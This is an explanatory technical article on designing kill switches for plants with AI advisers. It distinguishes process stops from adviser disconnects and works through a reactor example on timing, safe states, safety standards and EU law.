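# Kill-switch paths in AI-advised control systems: how to design them and when to rely on them

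## AI-advised control and the two kinds of kill switch

A kill switch quickly stops a machine or an industrial process when something goes wrong. Examples include the red button on a lathe and the system that drops the control rods into a nuclear reactor. Engineers have fitted such devices for generations. Plants have recently begun using artificial intelligence (AI) models to help decide how a process should run. The model reads the plant's measurements and recommends settings or actions, and an operator or a conventional controller carries them out. A model in that role is an *AI adviser*, whether or not a person has to approve its recommendations.

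In a plant with an AI adviser, "kill switch" can mean two things. A *process stop* brings the physical process to its *safe state*, the condition in which the hazard is absent or at a tolerable level. An *adviser disconnect* removes the AI's influence and leaves the process running under some other control. Designers who use one name for both can easily build a plant that has only one of them.

### The control loop and where the adviser joins it

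Most industrial processes run on control loops. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, defines a loop as sensors, a controller, actuators and the signals that pass between them. In a tank of liquid that has to stay at 60 °C, for example, a sensor might measure 63 °C. The controller compares this with the *setpoint*, the value it has to hold, and sends a signal to an actuator, here a valve that lets more cooling water through. The liquid cools, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. If the cooling water arrives warmer in the afternoon, the loop corrects for that disturbance too, without human intervention.

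The loop cannot tell whether 60 °C is a sensible temperature. An operator, an engineer or an optimising program chooses that setpoint. An AI adviser fits naturally here, one step above the loop, recommending setpoints for ordinary controllers to hold. It can also join lower down and choose the valve positions itself. If the adviser recommends a bad setpoint, the controller will at least hold the process steady at the wrong value, whereas a bad valve position acts on the process directly unless engineers have put limits in between.

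*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance issued in December 2025 by the American and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, places AI on the Purdue model, a common map of plant computing. The map runs from level 0 (sensors and actuators) through local controllers and control-room systems to levels 4 and 5 (the business networks). The agencies find predictive machine-learning models mostly at levels 0 to 3, close to the process, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly on the business networks. They say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant.

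### Three levels of authority

How much harm a bad recommendation can do depends on what the adviser may do with it. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, a framework for checking the actions that language models recommend to plant operators, distinguish three levels:

- **A0, advisory.** The model may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest that somebody more senior take over. It may not issue an instruction to change the plant.
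- **A1, supervised.** The model may propose corrective actions within bounds, and a person approves each one.
- **A2, constrained autonomous.** The model works within a fixed list of action types and a fixed operating range. In plant terms, its settings can reach the controller without a person approving each one, and the safety limits stay out of its reach.

The scheme comes from a white paper and has no official standing, but any plant could adopt one of its rules. Authority may narrow during an episode, for example when a sensor becomes doubtful, but it may never widen because the model's output indicates that a broader action is necessary.

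All three levels are in industrial use. At A0, the system gives warnings and people decide what to do about them. TotalEnergies has tried a Honeywell system of this kind at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. The system warns operators of dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators had acted on at least two of the alerts, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). The company dropped a second use, predicting when to switch the coker unit's drums, because switching also depends on conditions outside the model's scope.

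Evonik's COMPAS system, used in Marl and Antwerp, goes a little further by calculating an efficient operating point within seconds and showing it on a dashboard. The operator then decides what to do. Evonik puts the steam savings at around six percent in the first applications. COMPAS could be classed as A0 or A1, since it suggests a specific way to run the plant but doesn't control it.

The Japanese company ENEOS Materials moved a distillation tower from manual control through A1 to A2. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the tower's level steady and recover waste heat. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning model, which learns by trial and error, on a simulator of the tower. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's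 ordinary control computers (A1). The company then let the model set the valves itself within rule-based limits (A2). Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports that the model ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, that the tower used about 40% less steam over the following year than under manual control, and that the model has been in routine service for more than four years.

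ENEOS is no longer the only company at that level. In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents directly control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and that they connect through the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still apply. In June 2026 Honeywell showed a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, in which AI agents make some decisions for the operator (Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations*, 2026).

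These accounts come from the companies involved, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage of ENEOS. Four uneventful years are good evidence about the AI's control of the tower but very little evidence about the shutdown systems behind it, because those systems act only when something goes wrong.

The kind of disconnect a plant needs depends on the AI's level of authority. At A0 an operator can ignore the screen, and at A1 the operator can stop approving settings. At A2 settings go through without anyone's approval, so the plant needs a real switch in the path that carries them and a *fallback controller*, a simpler automatic or manual control that is ready to take over at once. The cyber-security agencies advise caution at this level because a problem can escalate before the operators notice it.

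### A reactor with an adviser

One example is a stirred steel vessel in which two chemicals react and give off heat. A feed valve controls how fast one of them enters, and cooling water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. Ordinary controllers hold the feed rate and the coolant at their setpoints. An AI adviser reads the temperatures and flows and recommends a feed rate and coolant settings to raise output or save energy. An operator approves each recommendation, so the adviser works at A1. If the plant applied the settings without approval, within fixed limits, the same adviser would work at A2.

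An *exothermic* reaction, one that gives off heat, can go into *thermal runaway*. This begins when the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. The surplus heat warms the mixture, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives a rule of thumb that the rate of heat production doubles with every 10 °C rise. Heat removal increases only linearly with temperature.

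This combination is dangerous because the mixture recovers from small upsets but not from larger ones. If the mixture is 10 °C above the coolant, with heat production and removal in balance and plenty of material left to react, warming it by 10 °C doubles production. Removal also doubles, because the gap between mixture and coolant grows from 10 to 20 °C. After another 10 °C, production is four times its original rate and removal only three times. After another 10 °C, production is eight times its original rate and removal four times. An upset of less than 10 °C dies away because removal exceeds production in that range. Beyond 10 °C, production exceeds removal by more with every degree, so the mixture keeps heating up. An operator who has seen twenty small upsets settle therefore has no evidence that a larger one will.

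In this reactor's safe state, the feed is shut and the cooling is running. Shutting the feed stops the supply of fresh reactant, and the cooling removes the heat from whatever is still in the vessel. Cutting all power to the plant, which is what many people imagine a kill switch doing, would stop both the coolant pump and the stirrer, and poor mixing lets hot spots form.

According to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a review of 90 runaway accidents, if a power failure stops the cooling while unreacted material remains, the reaction continues and the temperature rises in proportion to the amount left. The heat may then set off a second reaction in which the mixture decomposes and gets even hotter. Cutting the power with a master switch, which is right for a lathe, could therefore cause the accident that the reactor's kill switch is meant to prevent.

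### Why neither switch replaces the other

If the reactor's coolant pump fails, the adviser may still have worked perfectly. Disconnecting it changes nothing, because the heat comes from the chemical reaction and the cooling has stopped. The plant needs a process stop that shuts off the feed and restores cooling, for instance by starting a standby pump. The European Commission names cooling system failure as the most frequent cause of thermal runaway.

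A disconnect can also come too late when the settings were the problem. SafeChE (2021), a University of Michigan safety teaching resource, describes an accident in a process that had made hundreds of batches without trouble. Early in the feed, one batch overheated to almost 50 °C. The plant stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C, which was too cold, and started feeding again. When the feed was complete, the available cooling could not control the temperature. The reactor exploded, and its top landed about 150 metres away. Nobody was hurt, but the direct cost exceeded two million pounds.

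No AI was involved in that accident, but an adviser that chooses feed rates and coolant settings could create the same hazard. By the British regulator's rule of thumb, a mixture at 25 °C reacts at less than a fifth of its rate at 50 °C, so reactant fed in cold tends to accumulate and release its heat later. If an adviser had chosen those settings, neither switching it off nor closing the feed valve after the feed was complete would have removed the unreacted material from the vessel. A process stop has to act while it can still prevent an accident, so its design depends heavily on the time available, called the *process safety time*.

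An AI adviser can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong response, so even a good adviser can't be relied on to deal with the faults it finds. Misra and colleagues show this using cooling loss in an exothermic reactor. The model may identify the fault but base its recommendation on a suspect flow measurement, recommend an action that breaks a procedure, or propose its remedy after the process has crossed a safety boundary.

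Suppose instead that the reactor is running normally, at the right temperature, but the adviser begins to recommend settings that nobody can explain. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, a central engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, said that when faced with something unexplained, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. Keeping the plant running means turning off the adviser rather than the reactor.

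ENEOS has such a switch, which lets operators stop the AI and return to conventional control through the DCS. The alarms and *interlocks* (automatic blocks on unsafe actions) stay active throughout. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

A process stop would be a poor substitute in Ashcraft's situation. It would halt production and perhaps ruin the batch. It also carries its own risks, since the European Commission includes special start-up and shut-down issues, and procedure steps out of order, among the events that can set off an accident. And it leaves the adviser connected, so the same strange recommendations may return as soon as the plant restarts. An operator whose only switch stops the whole plant has a strong reason to wait, but could act on a mere suspicion if another switch disconnected the adviser with little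 disruption.

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that any process that uses AI should have a way to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and that the plant's safety procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. They also want owners to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant defaults to its non-AI systems, so that disconnecting the AI doesn't have to wait for a person to decide.

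Some emergencies call for both switches. If an A2 adviser has driven the reactor towards its temperature limit, the process stop comes first, since the heat is the immediate danger. The disconnect should follow at once, or the adviser may keep changing the coolant settings while the reactor cools.

### The parts of a stop path

The *stop path* is everything that must work for a process stop to happen, from trigger to actuator. In the reactor, the trigger might be a temperature sensor reading that crosses a limit or an operator who presses a button. The signal goes to a *logic solver*, a relay or safety controller that turns the trigger into a stop command. The command goes to the *final elements*, the devices that physically carry it out. Here, these are the feed valve, which must close, and the coolant equipment, which must run. The path also includes the wiring, any power or compressed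 air the devices need, and, if the trigger is a button, the person who has to notice the problem and decide to press it.

Engineers call an event that requires the stop path to act a *demand*. Demands are rare on a well-run plant, so faults in the stop path can stay hidden. A feed valve that has stuck open in normal service can look healthy for years because it hasn't needed to close, whereas a failed controller is soon noticed because the process drifts. Plants look for hidden faults with periodic *proof tests*. The chance that the stop path will not work when a demand occurs is its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD).

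*Fail-safe design* addresses part of this problem by making common faults lead to the safe state. For instance, a stop button can hold a circuit closed during normal running, so that either pressing the button or a broken wire opens the circuit and triggers the stop. A broken wire may then cause a needless shutdown, but operators will not discover during an emergency that it had disabled the button. The reactor's feed valve can use a spring that closes it when it loses air or power, while the coolant valve needs a spring that opens it.

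A spring cannot drive a coolant pump, so the safe state of this reactor depends on an energy supply that must survive the emergency. The European Commission notes that redundant electric power can be important for finishing a reaction safely in a power cut. Fail-safe design also does not help when a fault blocks the safe movement itself. If solids have jammed the feed valve open, the spring cannot close it.

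Many hazardous plants do not leave the stop to the ordinary control system. They install a *safety instrumented system* (SIS), a set of sensors, logic solver and final elements that brings the process to its safe state automatically and stands apart from normal control. On the reactor, the SIS would read its own temperature sensor and shut the feed at a fixed limit, whatever the adviser, the controller or the operator happened to be doing at the time. Two international standards matter most here:

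- IEC 61508 governs the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable electronic safety-related systems in general, meaning safety that depends on those systems working correctly.
- IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries; its first part, as IEC (2016) summarises it, sets requirements for specifying, designing, installing, operating and maintaining an SIS.

Designers keep the SIS separate to prevent *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables two or more parts meant to back each other up. Suppose the reactor's designers save money by having the adviser, the temperature controller and the SIS share a single sensor, which drifts until it reads 15 °C too low. Because the mixture appears cool, the adviser recommends more feed and the controller reduces the cooling. The SIS does not trip because the reading is well below its limit. The shutdown system is therefore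 not independent of the controller, since both rely on the same faulty sensor. A similar failure can occur at the other end of the shutdown path. If an emergency button and an automatic trip both stop the reactor by closing the same feed valve, neither will work when that valve jams.

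## Specifying the stop: hazards, safe state and time

Engineers specify a stop before they choose its sensors and valves. They list the hazards, define a safe state for each, and then decide which equipment the stop acts on, how quickly it must act and how people end it. The order matters because each decision depends on earlier ones. For example, a designer who picks a response time first cannot know whether it is short enough.

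### How a hazard becomes a requirement

Negri (2026) works through this for an Amazon warehouse robot in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a presentation to a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The robot carries goods among people at up to 2 metres per second. A neural network locates the people by combining data from a laser scanner and a depth camera.

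Negri uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that examines the commands passing between controllers. It starts with the losses to avoid, such as the death of a worker, and then identifies the hazards that lead to them, such as a robot moving fast near a person. The analyst then takes each command in turn and asks what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time. The answers become requirements. For the robot's stop command, they include these:

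| What goes wrong | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The stop never comes | Workers wear yellow vests, which the network's training did not cover | Detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios |
| The stop comes late | 50 robots run on a system designed for 20, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds (ms) | Issue the command within 100 ms of detecting a person in 95% of cases, and always within 150 ms |
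| The command gets lost | Radio interference blocks it | The robot acknowledges within 10 ms, or the sender repeats the command up to three times |
| The robot moves off too soon | The network regains confidence while a person is still 0.8 m away | At least 95% of safety interventions work, and fewer than 2% create a new hazard |

In several of these cases nothing is broken. One of Negri's scenarios has 15 people and eight other robots in view, and the total delay reaches 116 ms although each component stays within its specification. An analysis of how each component could fail would probably miss this.

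Negri argues that the usual machine-safety standards assume designers can fully specify a machine's behaviour and list its faults, and that neither assumption holds for robots that rely on machine learning. That is a good reason to analyse the AI's commands in this way. It is a weaker objection to applying the standards to the stop device itself, because a relay that cuts a motor's power still behaves as its designers specified.

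The 100 ms requirement counts from when the robot detects a person, so it sets no limit on the stop if the network misses someone. A 98% target allows up to 1,000 such misses in 50,000 scenarios. The limit may also exclude the time the network takes to detect the person. Negri rates the existing motion controller as meeting the limit, but the same analysis lists a stop that comes too late because the AI takes 150 ms. A safer specification would start timing when the person steps into the robot's path. At full speed, the robot travels 20 cm for every 100 ms that passes before it starts to brake.

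All these figures are design targets. In March 2026 the analysis and simulations were still in progress, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the first pilot, which was to use ten robots.

### The reactor's hazards and safe states

The same questions apply to the reactor's adviser. The analysis has to cover causes outside the AI, such as a failed coolant pump, as well as several that the adviser introduces.

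*Missing advice* is easy to overlook. Suppose the adviser lowers the feed rate every afternoon as the cooling water warms up. If its data link fails at noon one day, the last approved feed rate stays in effect while the cooling gets weaker, and the operator's screen may look normal.

*Bad advice* can come from accurate readings, for instance when a new supplier's raw material reacts faster than anything in the training data.

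*Late advice* was right when the adviser calculated it but may no longer be. Recommendations at A1 are especially prone to this because they wait for the operator's approval. A specification can give each recommendation an expiry time, after which the operator can no longer approve it.

Advice can also stay in force too long. If the adviser increases the cooling for a hot afternoon and doesn't reduce it in the evening, the mixture gets too cold and unreacted material builds up, as in the accident SafeChE describes.

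The next step is to write down a safe state for each hazard. For the reactor, a simplified list might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible causes | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture overheats | Coolant pump fails; adviser recommends too much feed; adviser falls silent as cooling weakens | Feed shut, full cooling, stirrer running |
| Unreacted material builds up in a cold mixture | Adviser keeps the cooling too high for too long | Feed shut, stirrer running, temperature held steady while the material reacts |
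| The contents stop mixing | Stirrer fails while the adviser, seeing a normal temperature, keeps recommending feed | Feed shut, cooling running, stirrer off until somebody has assessed a restart |

All three hazards require shutting the feed, so a single feed valve can serve them all, but the rest of the response differs. Full cooling is essential for an overheating mixture, but in a cold one it would slow the reaction further and leave the unreacted material in place. Restarting a failed stirrer can mix separated reactants all at once. If the specification said only "make the reactor safe", a programmer could reasonably write one automatic sequence for all three hazards that would be wrong for two of them.

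Some processes have no safe stopped state at all, and those need a fallback that keeps them running.

### What the stop acts on

The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out the rules for emergency stops on machines. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action starts, such as pressing a button. A button's *span of control* is the equipment it stops. This is normally the whole machine, but designers may choose a smaller span if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily.

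The reactor needs that exception. Its emergency button should shut the feed valve and stop the feed pump, but leave the coolant pump and stirrer running. ISO also requires a design in which nobody has to think through the consequences before pressing the button, so the designers have to do that in advance. If the button also stopped the coolant, an operator would have to work out during an emergency whether pressing it would help.

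Spans may overlap, but people must be able to tell which button stops what. This gets harder when one AI advises several reactors. A process stop might cover one reactor while the adviser disconnect covers all. If one reactor trips, an adviser that is still connected might recommend more feed for the others to make up for the lost output. Designers should therefore specify whether a stop on one reactor also suspends advice to the rest.

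ISO 13850 leaves the electrical details to another standard, IEC 60204-1, which sorts stops into categories according to what happens to the power:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the machine's actuators at once. A motor then coasts to a halt unless a brake stops it.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, and cuts it once the machine has stopped.
- Category 2 also slows the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

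ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and the choice between them depends on the risk assessment. A warehouse robot with a tall load might need category 1, because sudden braking could tip the load over. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, such as waiting for someone to cross the aisle. Category 2 isn't acceptable in an emergency because the motors stay powered, so a fault in the control system could set the robot moving again.

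These categories describe moving machinery, and no single one fits the whole reactor. The spring-closing feed valve resembles category 0, but the coolant pump has to keep running. ISO requires that an emergency stop leave other safety functions intact, and it notes that some auxiliary equipment may have to keep running, such as a magnetic chuck that would drop the workpiece if it lost power. The reactor's specification should therefore define a separate stop action for each valve, pump and motor.

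An emergency stop must also be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without disabling protective functions such as fire suppression. On the reactor, no trial, training or maintenance mode may give the adviser's settings priority over the stop. ISO allows an emergency stop only as an addition to other safeguards, so the automatic temperature trip must be able to prevent the accident even if nobody presses the button.

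### How fast the stop has to be

The deadline for a stop comes from the *process safety time*, the time from the initiating fault to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. In the illustrative reactor, this is 240 seconds from when the coolant pump fails. The temperature takes 90 seconds to reach the *trip point*, the limit at which the stop path must act, leaving 150 seconds to prevent the harmful event.

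The stop path uses up some of this time. The temperature sensor lags by 10 seconds because the metal sleeve around it has to warm up first. The logic solver then takes 1 second, and the feed valve takes 15 seconds to close.

| Time since the pump failed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Cooling stops and the mixture starts to heat up |
| 90 s | The mixture reaches the trip point |
| 100 s | The sensor reading reaches the trip point |
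| 101 s | The logic solver sends the stop command |
| 116 s | The feed valve is fully closed |
| 240 s | The harmful event, if nothing had intervened |

The response takes 10 + 1 + 15 = 26 seconds, which leaves 150 − 26 = 124 seconds. A person who had to notice the problem and press a button would use part of those 124 seconds.

The budget also shows which improvements are worth paying for. A faster logic solver could save at most 1 second, and a valve that closed twice as fast would save 7.5 seconds. The choice of trip point matters much more. Suppose the operators ask for a higher trip point to reduce false alarms, and the mixture reaches it only after 150 seconds. The stop path would be as fast as before, but the margin would drop from 124 seconds to 64.

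The real margin is less than 124 seconds, because the material already in the vessel keeps reacting after the valve closes. The true deadline is the last moment at which shutting the feed and restoring the cooling would still keep the temperature below the danger level. If calculations put that moment at 200 seconds, the margin is 84 seconds. The standby coolant pump has to meet the same deadline. If it takes longer to start than the valve takes to close, the pump determines the response time.

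The AI adviser can change the time budget without touching the stop path. The process safety time of 240 seconds holds for one fault at one set of operating conditions. If the adviser raises the feed rate, the mixture gives off more heat, and the temperature reaches the danger level sooner after a pump failure. Suppose that at the highest feed rate the temperature rises twice as fast. The process safety time is then 120 seconds, and the temperature reaches the trip point after 45 seconds, leaving 75. The sensor, logic solver and valve still need 26 seconds, so the margin is only 49 seconds.

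An optimising adviser is likely to move the plant towards such conditions because output is higher there. The specification should therefore use the shortest process safety time in the range the adviser may recommend. If that is too short, the engineers can narrow the range or build a faster stop. They also have to repeat the calculation whenever somebody widens the range, even if the safety equipment is unchanged.

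The overheating hazard now has a testable requirement: when the mixture reaches the trip point, the feed valve closes fully within 26 seconds, and the coolant supply and stirrer run, whatever the adviser recommends. In practice the limit would be somewhat longer than 26 seconds, because valves slow down with age, but still well short of the true deadline.

### Keeping the process stopped

Once the feed is shut and the cooling restored, the temperature falls back below the trip point. If the stop ended then, the valve would reopen by itself and feed fresh reactant into a mixture that might still contain a lot of unreacted material. The temperature could then rise and trip the stop again.

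A *latching* stop prevents this by staying in force until somebody resets it. ISO's rules require emergency stops to latch until a person deliberately resets them, and start commands must have no effect on the stopped equipment before then. The reset must only make a start possible, not start the machine itself, and the instructions must tell people to inspect the machine first.

Negri's warehouse robot scenario shows why an AI should not decide when to end a stop. The robot starts moving again because the network's confidence has recovered, although the person is still 0.8 metres away and the danger has not changed.

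For the reactor, the specification should list the conditions for a reset. An interlock can check that the temperature is back in its normal range, but it can't easily check whether somebody has found the cause or estimated how much unreacted material remains, so those two checks need a procedure and a signature. The temperature range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, since the batch in SafeChE's account was too cold when the feed resumed.

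The adviser needs its own rule. At A2, where settings reach the controller without approval, the adviser may keep sending feed rates throughout the shutdown. If the controller stores the latest one, the feed could return at full rate as soon as an operator restarts the reactor. The controller should discard those settings and restart from zero feed, with the adviser disconnected until the process is steady. The disconnect should also latch, because software that automatically reconnects after a network fault could otherwise undo an operator's decision to switch the adviser off.

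### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws directly concern these switches. The first is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. Its emergency-stop clause, section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III, resembles ISO 13850. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it must work in every operating mode. The stop must hold until someone releases it, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not trigger one. Machinery is exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce its risk.

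Under section 1.2.1, on control systems, the manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Once somebody has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep to its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. If the regulation covered the reactor's controls, an adviser that could raise its own trip point would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

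The regulation also requires an outside assessment of self-evolving safety components that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model trained once and then frozen would count. A manufacturer can avoid the question by keeping machine learning out of the stop path.

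The second law is the AI Act, which has special requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. Paragraph 4(e) of its clause on human oversight, *Article 14* (European Commission), requires that the people who oversee these systems be able to intervene in their operation or interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that they come to a halt in a safe state. Under paragraph 4(d), overseers must also be able to disregard or override a system's output, and under 4(b) they should stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

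Article 14 requires a stop for the AI system, whereas the Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop that acts on the hazardous process itself. On the reactor, the Article 14 stop would probably be the adviser disconnect, with a fallback controller to make the halt safe. A supplier could therefore provide a button that satisfies Article 14 but does nothing to stop the reactor from overheating.

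The requirements for high-risk AI do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The main dates are now:

- 20 January 2027: the Machinery Regulation applies, including its emergency-stop clause.
- 2 December 2027: the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to the uses listed in its Annex III, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply.
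- 2 August 2028: the high-risk requirements apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and pressure equipment.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under these AI Act requirements only if their design later changes significantly.

The Omnibus also moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so Article 14 will not apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, a form of secondary legislation, that apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

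According to the French organisation EUROGIP, the change appeals to manufacturers because they should not in principle need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that it leaves workers' safeguards unsettled until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages, and nobody can find out why. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

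Their concern is more serious for AI that detects danger than for the stop button. The button's legal requirements take effect in January 2027 whatever happens to the delegated acts, and so does the outside assessment for self-evolving safety components, which might cover the forklift's AI. But machinery will have to wait for Article 14's requirements on understanding the AI and guarding against over-reliance.

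The reactor could fall under more than one of these regimes, because its motor-driven stirrer may count as machinery and its vessel as pressure equipment, which remains in Section A. If the adviser is a high-risk safety component of the pressure equipment, Article 14 will apply to it directly from August 2028. The owner needs legal advice at the specification stage, because the rules that apply determine which stop functions the supplier has to provide.

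### Whether an optimising adviser is a safety component

The high-risk requirements could still apply to the reactor's adviser, even though its supplier might argue that it is not a safety component because it exists to raise output and save energy. The European Union's Omnibus adds an Article 6(1a), which excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation. However, Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

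The consequences of the adviser's failure therefore matter more than its supplier's intent. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though efficiency is not a safety function. An AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a larger bill. The guidelines date from May 2026, before the final Omnibus text, but the failure test illustrated here remains in the law.

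By that test, an A2 adviser that sets the reactor's feed rate and cooling looks like a safety component, because bad settings could start a runaway. The case is weaker at A1, where an operator approves the settings, but it may still hold because the guidelines cover systems that "control or influence" hazardous processes.

The supplier's best argument is that an independent safety instrumented system would shut the feed before anyone came to harm. The guidelines leave some room for this, because they require the danger to be more than theoretical and to be assessed in the context of the product. However, they also define endangerment as an increase in hazard, and an adviser that repeatedly pushes the reactor towards its trip point makes the plant depend more often on a shutdown system that might fail. Until the Commission or a court decides whether such an adviser is a safety component, it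 is safer to assume that it is.

Even then, it is high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product it belongs to also requires a third-party conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety component more narrowly, as one that is designed or intended to fulfil a safety function and is sold separately. A pure optimiser does not meet that definition, so the compulsory assessment of self-evolving safety components would not apply to it. The delegated acts due by 2028 could still cover it, because they will use the AI Act's classification.

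The supplier would lose the argument if it added a feature that predicts runaway and shuts the reactor down. The Commission's draft lists a nearly identical feature, an AI intended to predict runaway pressure and trigger a shutdown, as an example of a safety function.

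## Choosing what triggers the stop: people, instruments or AI

A stop path that can close the reactor's feed valve in time still needs a trigger. This could be an operator who presses a button, an instrument that detects when a measurement passes a fixed limit, or an AI monitor trained to recognize trouble. These triggers detect different problems, and engineers can predict the failures of some much better than others.

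### A person at the button

People notice things that nobody thought to measure. An operator can smell a solvent leak, hear a stirrer bearing grinding or see the wrong label on a drum, and stop the reactor even though none of these is in the specification. However, the operator may not react in time.

Suppose the coolant pump fails and an alarm sounds when the mixture reaches the trip point. The operator needs 30 seconds to notice the alarm, 120 seconds to work out what is wrong and 30 seconds to reach and press the button. That takes 180 seconds in total, but the harmful event occurs 150 seconds after the alarm.

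An earlier alarm would help, but not enough. The coolant flow drops as soon as the pump fails, so an alarm on the flow would warn the operator 90 seconds before the mixture reaches the trip point. The table compares the possibilities, with times counted from the pump failure. It assumes that the flow sensor responds at once and that the button acts directly on the valve.

| What sets off the stop | Signal | Feed valve closed |
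|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip on coolant flow | 0 s | 16 s |
| Automatic trip on temperature | 100 s | 116 s |
| Operator, after a coolant-flow alarm | 0 s | 195 s |
| Operator, after a temperature alarm | 100 s | 295 s |

The harmful event comes at 240 seconds, and shutting the feed after 200 seconds might be too late to prevent it. With the flow alarm, an operator who did everything right would have 5 seconds to spare. At the highest feed rate, the process safety time is 120 seconds, so the same operator would be far too late. The reactor needs an automatic trip, with the button as an addition to it.

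*Layers-of-protection analysis* (LOPA) leads to the same answer. Analysts list the independent safeguards against an accident and multiply their probabilities of failure. They commonly give a trained operator's response to an alarm a PFD of 0.1, a one-in-ten chance of failure. This requires that the alarm be independent of whatever caused the problem, that the action be simple and written down, and that the operator have enough time. Ten minutes is a common minimum, and many companies require more. The reactor allows four minutes in all, so the operator doesn't count as a safeguard against this hazard. Counting the operator anyway would make the accident look ten times rarer than it is.

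The slow hazard, a build-up of unreacted material in a cold mixture, may take an hour or more to develop, which gives a person time to check the feed records, ask a colleague and stop the feed. An operator could therefore qualify for the risk-reduction credit, provided something alerts them to the problem.

An AI adviser can make the operator less reliable at triggering the stop. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. The aid was very reliable, but when it failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without an aid. When it recommended something wrong, they followed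 it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments were correct and visible.

The first result describes a situation that the reactor's operator will face, although experienced plant operators know their reactor better than students in a laboratory do and have more to lose. If the adviser has been right for months and shows nothing unusual, its silence looks like evidence that all is well. The operator who approved the last feed rate also has to decide that it was a mistake.

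The main international document on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024; reissued in India as BIS, 2024). It acknowledges that a human supervisor sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can even add to it. In its example, a driver who can't see why an automated car is going so slowly takes over, unaware of black ice on the road. On the reactor, an operator might override an adviser that had cut the feed for a good reason it couldn't explain. Overriding the adviser to increase the feed should therefore be harder than triggering a stop.

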